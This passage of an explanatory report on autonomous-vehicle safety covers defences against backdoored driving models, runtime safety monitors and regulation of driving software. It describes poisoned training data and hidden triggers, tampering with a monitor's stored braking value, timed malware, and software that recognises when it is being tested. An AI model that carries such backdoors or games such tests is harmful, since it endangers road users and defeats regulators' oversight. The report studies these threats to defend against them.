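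*Certified training* offers a mathematical guarantee instead. One approach adds random noise during training so that small alterations cannot change the result. Another, which is easier to check by hand, splits the data into 101 parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote. If an attacker has altered 16 pictures, at most 16 models are affected, because each picture is in only one part. If 90 models vote "stop" and 11 vote "speed limit", at least 74 would have voted "stop" without the attack, so the attack did not change the answer. The same reasoning applies to any picture the models are shown, including one with the trigger.

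The guarantee requires the developer to run 101 models, each trained on only about 1% of the data and therefore less accurate. The lidar experiment altered 16 of 3,260 frames, and splitting that set would leave about 32 frames per model. With 10 million frames, each part would be large enough, but an attacker who altered the same share of frames would affect every part. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who changes the finished weights.

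Researchers have tried some of these defences on driving models. Chen and colleagues used a backdoor triggered by a set of movements by nearby cars. They found that most existing defences did not apply because they are designed for a fixed trigger, such as a patch. They tested two that work during training. The first smoothed the recorded paths of vehicles to blur any unusual pattern. It helped somewhat when the backdoor made the car brake suddenly, but less when it made the car turn. The second, DP-SGD, limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds noise, but the failure rate with the trigger stayed at 100%.

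Burbano and colleagues' guarantee for simple controllers is still the most encouraging result on driving software. Training the planner on clean data failed to defend against the backdoored video world model. Shuai and colleagues argue that such a backdoor is hard to detect at the perception stage because the damage appears only later, in the plan.

### What provenance adds

When inspection cannot settle whether a model has a backdoor, a developer can still check where the model came from. A useful record would contain a hash of every dataset, the names of those who collected and labelled each part, the training code, and a signed hash of the weights after each stage. If someone swapped the weights after training, the new weights would not match the signed hash. If a labelling contractor turned out to be dishonest, the developer could find every model trained on that contractor's labels and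 retrain it without them, instead of searching for a backdoor it might never find.

The record has to cover any model the developer builds on, as well as the developer's own work. In Shuai and colleagues' experiment, a full account of the planner's training data would not have revealed the tampering, because the altered videos were used to train the world model on which the planner was built. A company that starts from a public model therefore needs the same records from whoever trained it, and often cannot get them. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside data and models. They recommend provenance checks alongside careful data sourcing, testing and monitoring.

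Provenance can also help against some of the backdoors covered by the undetectability theorem. In the theorem's second result, the attacker uses honest data and an honest method, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. If the developer and an outside party choose the starting number for the random generator together, and someone else repeats the training and gets the same weights, that rules out this attack. Repeating the training would double the computing bill. Large training runs also rarely give identical results twice, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the developer would first have to make the process repeatable.

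Records cannot show that genuine data are harmless. In Parsons and Li's hypothetical roadside attack, the recordings would be authentic, the labels correct and every signature valid.

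## Can the car be built so that neither kind of fault causes a crash?

Tests, code review and backdoor detectors all miss some faults, so engineers also design cars to limit the harm a fault can do. Several of these designs work against both defects and tampering, because they respond to what the car is about to do, whatever the reason. They fail if the same defect or saboteur also affects the protective part.

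### A simple monitor beside complex driving software

Nobody can fully verify a driving network with millions of weights, but a program that only checks whether the car can still stop in time may be simple enough to prove correct. Engineers can therefore let the complex software drive and give a runtime monitor the power to override it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit this pairing to their co-author Lui Sha, who called it Simplex. It works in a loop:

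1. The driving software proposes an action, such as a path for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor checks it against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead.
3. If the action is within the limits, the car carries it out.
4. If not, a simpler controller takes over, usually by braking to a stop.

The monitor has to step in while a safe response still exists. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so a warning 5 metres from a wall comes too late for it to stop. Bansal and Yeghiazaryan's team proves its design safe only if the car starts with a safe action available and each safe action leaves another available.

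The fallback can also cause harm. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Engineers therefore need to analyse the hazards of the safe stop as carefully as those of ordinary driving.

### How far behind the next car is safe?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote a set of rules that a monitor can check, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. Under their following-distance rule, a gap is safe if the rear car could avoid a collision even if the front car braked hard and the rear car sped up briefly before reacting:

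d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b₁ is the least braking that the rear car will apply after the delay.
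- b₂ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The rear car speeds up to 21 m/s and covers 10.25 metres before it brakes. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25 metres.

d = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

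The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 metres |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 metres |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 metres |
| The front car is already stationary | 65.4 metres |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proved that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a separate formal proof for two cars travelling in the same direction.

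The proofs do not determine which values to use. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats b₁ as comfortable braking, so that cars rarely need an emergency stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because very cautious ones would prevent normal traffic flow. Following the rules also does not guarantee that the car will avoid every crash. A car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it, and a driver who cuts in 15 metres ahead immediately makes the gap too short.

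Within those limits, the rule works against both defects and tampering. In one of Burbano and colleagues' simulations, a backdoored cruise controller sped up as the car ahead slowed. A monitor with accurate distances would have ordered the car to brake once the gap became too short, even if nobody had found the backdoor. It would have done the same if a coding mistake had caused the acceleration.

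### When perception reports no obstacle

The rule needs a distance and two speeds. If the perception module misses the car ahead, the monitor has nothing to calculate and approves the path. A monitor that shares the driving software's perception can therefore correct bad planning but not a missed obstacle.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses geometry instead of a neural network to separate lidar points on the ground from points on objects. It does not classify the objects, because a car can avoid something without knowing what it is. The researchers could also calculate which obstacles the detector is certain to find. Obstacles farther away must be taller for detection to be certain.

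This calculation gives the car a speed limit. In the team's simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its guaranteed detection range for the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, was only about 21 metres. A car braking at 7.5 m/s² is guaranteed to stop within that distance only if it is travelling below 17.71 m/s, or about 40 miles per hour. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not oncoming cars.

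The team ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead. In a third of them, they deleted obstacles from the driving software's output before it reached the monitor. Below the speed limit, the car with the monitor had the same outcomes as a car that braked as hard as it could from the start. Above the limit, the car with the monitor crashed more often.

The team also tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring counted 163 misses. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that 153 came from inaccurate labels and 10 from a vehicle that the detector had split in two, so it had missed nothing. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,500, or higher because the same vehicle often appeared in successive frames. All 16 recorded scenes were in clear weather.

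This monitor brakes only for obstacles that the driving software has failed to report. If the software reports a pedestrian and drives at her anyway, the monitor does nothing. The researchers designed it this way because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the monitor cannot determine which is worse. But it would not detect sabotage of the planning module, so the car would also need a rule that checks the planned path.

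The earlier design could only bring the car to a full stop, which made it overcautious. The 2026 version first reports to the driving software which limit it has broken and requests a new action, and brakes only if that action also fails. It also lets the monitor use lane markings detected by the trained software, although safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on such output. The analysis models faults as random events that spread with fixed probabilities, so it does not cover an attacker who shifts the lane markings to make an obstacle seem to be outside the car's lane.

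*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds separate detectors and a rule-based checker to existing driving models. If the checker rejects every path, a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 5, suggests a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or going around the obstacle. The checker must approve this manoeuvre too. In simulations of unusual hazards, the system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases the car avoided a crash but then stood still because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre. The system also adds trained models, any of which could have its own defects or backdoors.

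None of this makes a car obey a stop sign that its camera model has missed. A lidar monitor can detect the post but cannot read the sign. A monitor could check a stored map of stop signs, which would protect against both recognition errors and sticker backdoors. This would fail if the map were out of date or the saboteur could also edit it.

### Tampering with the monitor

A saboteur could change one stored number in the distance rule, b₁, from 4 to 8 m/s². The monitor would then accept a gap of 12.8 metres at 20 m/s. If the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car could brake at only 4 m/s², they would collide at a relative speed of about 11 m/s (24 miles per hour).

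Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023), in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks*, used a mathematical model to compare attacks on perception with attacks on the monitor. Without an attack, the probability of an accident within 100 hours was about 0.4%. Making the driving software overlook hazards ten times as often barely changed this probability. Weakening the monitor's response to correctly detected hazards raised it to 14%, and combining all five types of attack raised it to over 90%.

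The attack rates were assumed, not measured. The 14% is also hard to explain, because a tenfold increase in one accident rate should raise the total to about 4% at most. The study therefore supports its ranking of the attacks better than its exact figures. It gives makers a reason to have a different team write the monitor, sign it with a different key and store it where ordinary updates cannot change it.

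### Copies, diversity and voting

A backup computer helps if the first one loses power. But if both run the same program, they have the same defects and backdoors. Engineers therefore also use *diversity*, which means doing the same job with different sensors, algorithms or suppliers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independently built systems that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the chance that one system misses a danger in an hour of driving. Let c be a limit on how much more often two systems fail together than chance would predict, so that c is 1 if their failures are unrelated. Then:

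chance that the vote misses a danger ≤ 3cp²

If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, the vote misses a danger at most 3 times in 10 billion hours. Developers could then test each system for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion. But if a shared defect always makes all three systems fail together, the vote's failure rate rises to 1 in 100,000 hours. If a saboteur put the same backdoor in two of them, the vote can fail every time the trigger appears.

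Attackers can also choose when to interfere. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports about 2,000 simulated runs with software that combined data from several sensors. In these simulations, random interference with perception caused no crashes, while deliberately timed interference caused crashes in 52.6% of the relevant runs and emergency braking in 75.2%.

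The voting rule also affects how easily someone can force the car to stop. The table assumes three independent detectors, each of which misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one 1% of the time.

| The car brakes if | Real obstacles missed | False stops | Detectors needed to hide an obstacle | Detectors needed to force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports an obstacle | 0.0001% | 3% | 3 | 1 |
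| At least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| All three do | 3% | 0.0001% | 1 | 3 |

Two channels protect against a hidden feature only if no single person, supplier or update can alter both. A camera system and a lidar system from different companies may still share an open-source library, a labelling contractor or an update server. To protect against sabotage, a carmaker has to trace these shared dependencies as well as compare the sensors.

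### Separate networks and limits on remote commands

Many of a car's computers exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. Kosari and colleagues point out that every connected unit can read all the messages, that nothing proves who sent a message, and that one unit can block the others by flooding the network with high-priority messages. A unit with an outside connection, such as the entertainment system, can therefore give an attacker access to the brakes.

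Carmakers can put the brakes and steering on a separate network, behind a gateway that passes only a short list of messages. The gateway also stops a faulty entertainment unit from accidentally flooding the brake network. It must resist reprogramming, unlike the chip that let Miller and Valasek reach the Jeep's brakes. Even a perfect gateway would not stop a hidden feature in the driving software.

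Limits on remote commands protect against both mistakes and intruders. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour. If a signal takes 0.3 seconds each way, a car at that speed travels about 2.7 metres during the round trip. At 45 miles per hour it would travel 12 metres and crash with about 20 times as much energy. The car itself has to enforce the limit, because an intruder could remove a limit that existed only on the operator's screen.

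A maker can also restrict remote staff to choosing among paths that the onboard monitor has already approved. It could also limit each account to commanding one car at a time and require two people to approve a command to the whole fleet. None of these limits would have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Requiring the car to wait until its own sensors show the stop arms folded in might have, but a sensor fault could then leave the car waiting indefinitely.

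### Releasing updates in stages

A developer can send an update to 1% of the fleet first, then to 10%, then to half, and halt the rollout automatically if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from a defective update or a malicious one that acts immediately, but not from a hidden feature that waits until every car has the update.

The halt works only if a warning sign appears often enough. Waymo's school-bus fault led to only about one known citation a week across the whole fleet. At that rate, a trial on 1% of the fleet would have produced about one citation every two years.

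Monitor overrides are probably more frequent. Suppose a fleet normally has one override every 10,000 miles, and 30 trial cars drive a total of 40,000 miles in a week. The developer expects 4 overrides and sets the release to halt at 10. This threshold would halt a harmless update less than 1% of the time, and would almost certainly halt one that made overrides ten times as common. But it would halt an update that doubled them only 28% of the time, so the developer would need a longer trial or more cars to catch it reliably.

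### When safety and security measures conflict

A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain protects its passengers but gives attackers an easy way to block a road. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who could trigger such stops in hundreds of cars at once could cause gridlock like that which followed the city's 2025 power cut, and could time it for when ambulances were most needed. Stopping unnecessarily is also dangerous at speed, because human drivers often follow more closely than the distance rule allows.

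Developers can reduce this problem by giving the car responses between driving on and stopping abruptly, such as slowing down, checking with another sensor or moving to the side of the road before stopping. But each extra response adds software to verify, and slowing down instead of braking hard leaves the car less room to stop if the obstacle is real.

The brake network has a similar conflict. If the brakes accept only messages with a valid digital code, an intruder cannot easily send false ones, but a fault in checking the code, such as a lost cryptographic key, could make the brakes ignore a genuine command. If they accept any command to stop, that fault cannot disable them, but anyone who reaches the network can halt the car.

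Releasing a security patch in stages also carries a risk. If the trial stages take three weeks, many cars keep a known vulnerability during that time, and attackers may get hold of the patch and compare it with the old program to find the flaw. But if the company updates every car at once, a mistake in the patch affects the whole fleet. If an attack and a faulty patch would cause equal harm, the company should release the patch quickly only when an attack during those three weeks is more likely than a dangerous fault in the patch.

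The company can sometimes switch off the vulnerable function while it tests the patch. A robotaxi operator can also keep its cars off the road for a few days, which a company that sells cars to private owners cannot easily do.

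## What must a maker prove before the car may drive on public roads?

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, a system called *type approval*. In the United States, the maker itself certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can test the vehicle later.

Countries negotiate shared rules at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the two kinds of rules. UN Regulations are made under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulations are made under a 1998 agreement and apply in a country only once it writes them into its own law.

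### The UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

The forum adopted Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, in June 2020, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. An authority, or a testing company it appoints, first audits the maker's *cybersecurity management system*, the procedures for finding and handling threats throughout a vehicle's life. A maker that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the maker must then present a threat analysis and show how it has dealt with the risks. The assessors also test some of the protections on a real vehicle.

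An annex lists threats that every analysis must consider. Several involve insiders or suppliers:

- Staff abuse their access to the servers that communicate with vehicles.
- Someone alters software before it enters the update process, which itself works correctly.
- An attacker obtains the software provider's cryptographic keys.
- A supplier's hardware or software contains something that its designers built in to enable an attack.
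- Developers leave debugging ports, passwords or certificates in the finished product.

The second threat matches what happened at SolarWinds. The annex's countermeasures are general, such as "security controls" on servers and good practice in development. The annex does not require two-person review or reproducible builds. It has no entry for poisoned training data, although makers must also consider any relevant risk it does not list. It gives the maker the role of defender and does not cover attacks by the maker itself.

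Regulation 156 covers software updates. The maker must be able to identify every version of the approved software, keep data for checking its integrity (in practice, usually a hash), and protect updates from tampering. Before each release, the maker must work out whether the update affects any function that an authority has approved. If it does, the maker has to go back to the authority; otherwise it can send the update without asking. The maker makes this judgement itself, under a procedure that assessors have audited, and could easily decide that a change like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault is too minor to report.

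### Automated lane keeping

Regulation 157 also dates from June 2020. UNECE, the forum's parent body, calls it the "first regulatory step" for automated driving in traffic. Galassi, Lagrange and colleagues note that it covers Level 3 driving on motorways. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres per hour, and the forum later raised it to 130.

Parts of the regulation are precise enough to test on a track. When a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) at the moment the vehicle enters the lane satisfies this condition:

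TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed. The formula assumes that the car takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Assessors combine such tests with an audit of the maker's hazard analysis and safety concept. The maker can keep confidential documents on its own premises but must let the assessors inspect them. The regulation does not require anyone to search the code or the model's weights for a hidden function.

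### The worldwide regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, matching rules for automated driving under the two agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted for Global Technical Regulation 26.

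Neither set of rules binds any maker before 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on July 30. It takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object. That would take 13 objections, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of the global regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

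The rules cover Levels 3 to 5. The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and submit a safety case. After the cars go on sale, it must monitor them and report serious events. The rules also call for cybersecurity and update capabilities. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on these management and monitoring duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

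Governments were already proposing changes at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, whose papers GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises:

- Britain found requirements that no assessment covers, and assessments with no matching requirement.
- The European Commission proposed that makers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
- Japan pointed out that end-to-end models are hard to see into, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It proposed to list the problems first and amend the rules later.
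- Britain also asked governments to agree on what remote assistance, remote driving and remote shutdown mean before they write new requirements.

The proposals on end-to-end models and fleet-wide events concern two of the biggest differences between automated and older cars. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

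### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires performance tests, a safety management system, and documents that show the absence of unreasonable risk. It also covers cybersecurity and software updates. An amendment in March 2026 added an annex on automated valet parking.

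Makers set their own acceptance criteria, but unlike most rules of this kind, the regulation sets an indicative numerical target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet the target. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would take 2.3 years to reach that total, so authorities have to judge mostly from simulation and argument whether a car meets the target.

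The EU's general law on vehicle approval, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, was written after the Volkswagen scandal and goes further than the automated driving rules in two ways. It lets authorities and their testing companies demand access to any software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. It also bans makers from designing a vehicle to alter its performance during tests in a way that hides a failure to comply in normal use. Both provisions cover braking and steering as well as exhaust emissions. But an authority can approve a car without using its right to see the software.

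### The United States

As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. A maker certifies that its car meets the ordinary standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA does not review the driving software before sale. Some states, including California, require permits.

Companies must report certain crashes under an NHTSA order first issued in 2021. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for three more years, with fewer requirements. Crash reports help the agency find defects that have already caused harm, but not hidden features that have yet to be triggered.

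Recent federal proposals mostly remove obstacles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes its review of how 81 safety standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs. The Department of Transportation has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. On July 31, 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The possible chapters include safety cases and remote assistance, but not cybersecurity, which the agency covers in separate voluntary guidance.

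The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would bar companies from selling an automated driving system without a safety case showing that it poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to cover the hardware and software, the operating conditions, the hazard analyses, the maker's acceptance criteria, and how the car deals with pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles. NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked for it, and would not have to approve it before the car went on sale. States could not ban a system that had a safety case.

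The bill requires a written cybersecurity plan to protect against tampering, including intrusions and false control commands. The bill does not mention concealed functions, software that recognizes when it is being tested, or outside review of code and weights. A drafting error also weakens the plan's place in the safety case, which must explain how the vehicle meets the items in "paragraph (5)". In the introduced bill, those items, including the cybersecurity plan, are in paragraph (4).

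The likely reason is that the drafters deleted a paragraph that had appeared in a January discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives. The paragraph listed extra, optional contents for the safety case, including procedures for tracking every software change, assessing it before release and reversing it if necessary. Even though it was optional, the list would have been the bill's most useful provision against an unauthorised change.

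Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill on February 5, 2026, and it went to two House committees. It does not appear to have become law. Its deadline for a new crash-data rule, September 30, 2026, has passed.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the UN's, requiring automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The act leaves most of the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations. The government planned to license pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

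The act's most distinctive protection is that it makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information that matters to safety. Senior managers can be liable too. A maker would probably break this law by knowingly concealing a dangerous function, but it could not disclose one that an employee had hidden from it.

China's standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) became mandatory on January 1, 2026, initially for new vehicle types. They resemble UN Regulations 155 and 156, but contain more fixed technical requirements. For example, a car may not have a serious unaddressed vulnerability that a recognised database published more than six months earlier. An outsider can easily check this, but the rule covers only known flaws.

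By mid-2026, China's mandatory standard for automated driving had been drafted and was awaiting approval, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The standard sets safety requirements for each level of automation and adds standardised test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will be more detailed than the UN rules for Levels 3 and 4. Standard scenarios make results easier to compare, but they are easier for software to recognise, as Volkswagen's case showed.

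### Bans on defeat devices

The clearest bans on hidden features are in emissions law. EU Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as a design element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal use. American rules define it similarly, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. They also require makers to list every device that changes how the emission controls work. Volkswagen left its test-detection function off that list, so the regulator did not first have to prove what the function was for.

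American vehicle safety law has no equivalent list for driving software. A similar duty could require makers to declare every function that changes how a car drives in response to the date, the place or an outside message. An undeclared function would then be an offence, whatever excuse the maker gave for it. With a trained model, though, the maker may not be able to list everything that changes the car's behaviour.

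The existing bans also concern normal use. Suppose a car drives equally well in tests and on the road until someone sends it a secret message. This feature would probably fall outside the definition of a defeat device, because it does not make the car behave differently in tests and no one would expect the message in normal driving. Other laws against sabotage would apply.

| Rules | Position at the end of 2026 | Evidence against defects | Evidence against tampering | Outside examination of code, data or weights | Ban on concealed functions or test recognition |
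|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155, 156 and 157 | In force | Audit and driving tests (157) | Threat analysis, audit and security tests (155); update controls (156) | Mainly documents | None by name |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted by the forum; 185 due in January 2027 | Safety case, audit, three kinds of testing, monitoring | Cybersecurity and update capabilities | Assessors review the safety case | None in the published summaries |
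| EU | In force | Safety management system, documents and tests | Cybersecurity and update requirements | Authorities may demand access to software | Bans altering performance in tests to hide non-compliance |
| US federal rules | In force, but none specific to automated driving | Maker's own certificate; crash reports | Voluntary guidance | None before sale | Emissions only |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Bill | Safety case, shown on request | Cybersecurity plan | None required | None |
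| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed; full system planned for 2027 | Safety standard; details in later regulations | Details in later regulations | Authorities can demand information | No specific ban, but hiding safety information is an offence |
| China | Cybersecurity and update standards in force; driving standard awaiting approval in June | Standard scenarios and requirements for each level (planned) | Audit, fixed requirements and tests | Mainly documents and vehicle tests | None in the ministry's announcements |

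### What an audit can reveal about one build

Most of these rules concern how a company works, so compliance may reveal little about the software in a particular car. A cybersecurity certificate can last three years. A maker that releases new software every eight weeks could issue about 19 releases under one certificate, and the auditors may never examine the code in any of them.

Regulators reply that tests alone would reveal even less. According to a recital to the EU's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, automated driving is so complex that authorities need the maker's documentation as well as performance tests. No authority could drive hundreds of millions of miles for every release. Approving each release from scratch would also delay urgent repairs. Makers can add that they assess every release themselves, as Waymo does with its twelve criteria.

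The reply is fairly convincing for ordinary defects. A company with poor procedures tends to release faulty software repeatedly, and monitoring on the road should reveal some of the faults. An audit can also make sabotage by one employee harder, if the auditors check that nobody can release code alone. Audits and monitoring do much less against a maker that hides a feature itself, because the maker writes the procedures, chooses which documents to prepare and sends in the monitoring reports.

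Some proposals would connect the assessment more closely to the actual software. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for "each ADS version", though it does not define "version". According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, another proposal would let assessors under the UN rules identify situations missing from a maker's evidence, request more tests and vary the conditions. These powers would make it harder for a maker to choose only favourable scenarios or program a car to recognise the test, but they would not make it harder to hide a trigger.

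A British government paper raises the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car that uses it. The supplier would then be audited separately, and carmakers could reuse the result. The paper also warns that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear which of them was legally responsible.

An authority could go further by choosing releases at random, rebuilding each from its source code and having specialists examine it. The version records that Regulation 156 requires would help it confirm that cars on the road run the same software. If a hidden feature were present in 10 of 20 releases, an authority that examined four at random would include at least one affected release 96% of the time. Its specialists would still have to recognise the feature, which is much harder in a trained model than in readable code. EU authorities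 can already legally demand the software for such a check, but EU rules do not require them to carry one out.

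## What can be done when the maker or supplier is not trusted?

Approval audits rely heavily on documents the maker prepares, so they offer little protection to a buyer who distrusts the maker. That buyer can look for ways the maker could interfere with the vehicle, control its connection to the outside world, insist on inspecting the software, or buy from somebody else.

### Two buses inside a mountain

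Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, has more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese maker Yutong, according to Fortune (2025). In 2025, Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL in an isolated environment inside a mountain. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, it examined the risks that the buses' cameras could send pictures out and that a supplier could use its access to the control systems to affect a bus.

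The cameras had no internet connection, but Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, which Yutong could reach through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable.

"In theory" means a route to the power supply existed. Ruter does not report that its testers stopped a bus this way, that Yutong had ever tried to, or that the software contained a command for doing so. According to Fortune, Ruter also said nobody could drive the buses remotely. ScandAsia describes the access as legitimate and meant for maintenance. Yutong therefore had a remote access function it could misuse, which is different from a hidden feature.

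electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) treats the low integration of the bus's systems as a sign that nobody had tried to conceal a backdoor. Ruter's own statement draws a more practical conclusion, which is that a bus with only one connection to the outside is easy to isolate. The test is weak evidence about concealment either way, because a hidden feature could have stayed inactive throughout.

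Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but even a buyer who trusts Yutong has to worry about outsiders exploiting similar flaws in the update system. The VDL bus did not have this risk because its software can only be updated through a physical connection, though this makes urgent repairs slower.

### What Yutong and other authorities said

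Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not vehicle control. It also said it stores data from EU vehicles in Frankfurt.

Ruter and Yutong may partly mean different things by "control", since a bus that loses battery power will stop even if nobody has touched its steering. But they also seem to disagree about how far Yutong's access reaches and whether the bus can update itself. The approval step protects Ruter only if something outside Yutong's control enforces it.

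In Denmark, the transport operator Movia cited findings presented at a conference by advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway. According to Newsday, Movia said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is compatible with Ruter's result if taking control means driving the bus rather than cutting its power. Movia added that the advisers saw a problem with all vehicles that have such electronics, not only Chinese ones. The Danish and British governments also looked into the buses, but neither appears to have published a result.

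Ruter is now building firewalls and setting stricter requirements for future purchases. It is also delaying signals to the buses so that its staff can examine updates first. It wants to act quickly because its present buses have roughly the functions of a 2016 car, while later models will have more driver assistance and automation, and their systems will be harder to separate. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, puts Yutong's worldwide fleet at about 110,000 buses, so a single harmful update could affect buses far beyond Oslo.

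### The US Connected Vehicle rule

The US Commerce Department's Connected Vehicle rule bans suppliers according to which government could give them orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) that it wants to prevent China and Russia from collecting sensitive data through cars and from manipulating the cars themselves. It describes a scenario in which many cars fail at the same time, block main roads and damage bridges or tunnels.

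BIS argues that the two governments can legally force companies to help their security services, and that China requires companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state before fixing them. It adds that a carmaker buying an automated driving system probably does not know all the data used to train it, or exactly how it reaches decisions. On this view, the carmaker could not rule out tampering.

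One critic told BIS that the threats were hypothetical and that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. BIS acknowledged that many of the risks were "forward-looking", but replied that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the drawbacks. Commerce also had a financial reason to act early. Rhodium Group, a research firm, notes that removing Chinese equipment from American 5G networks has been expensive and is unfinished.

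The rule took effect on March 17, 2025, but its bans start later:

| Starting point | What the rule bans |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Importing or selling cars with covered software from companies under Chinese or Russian control |
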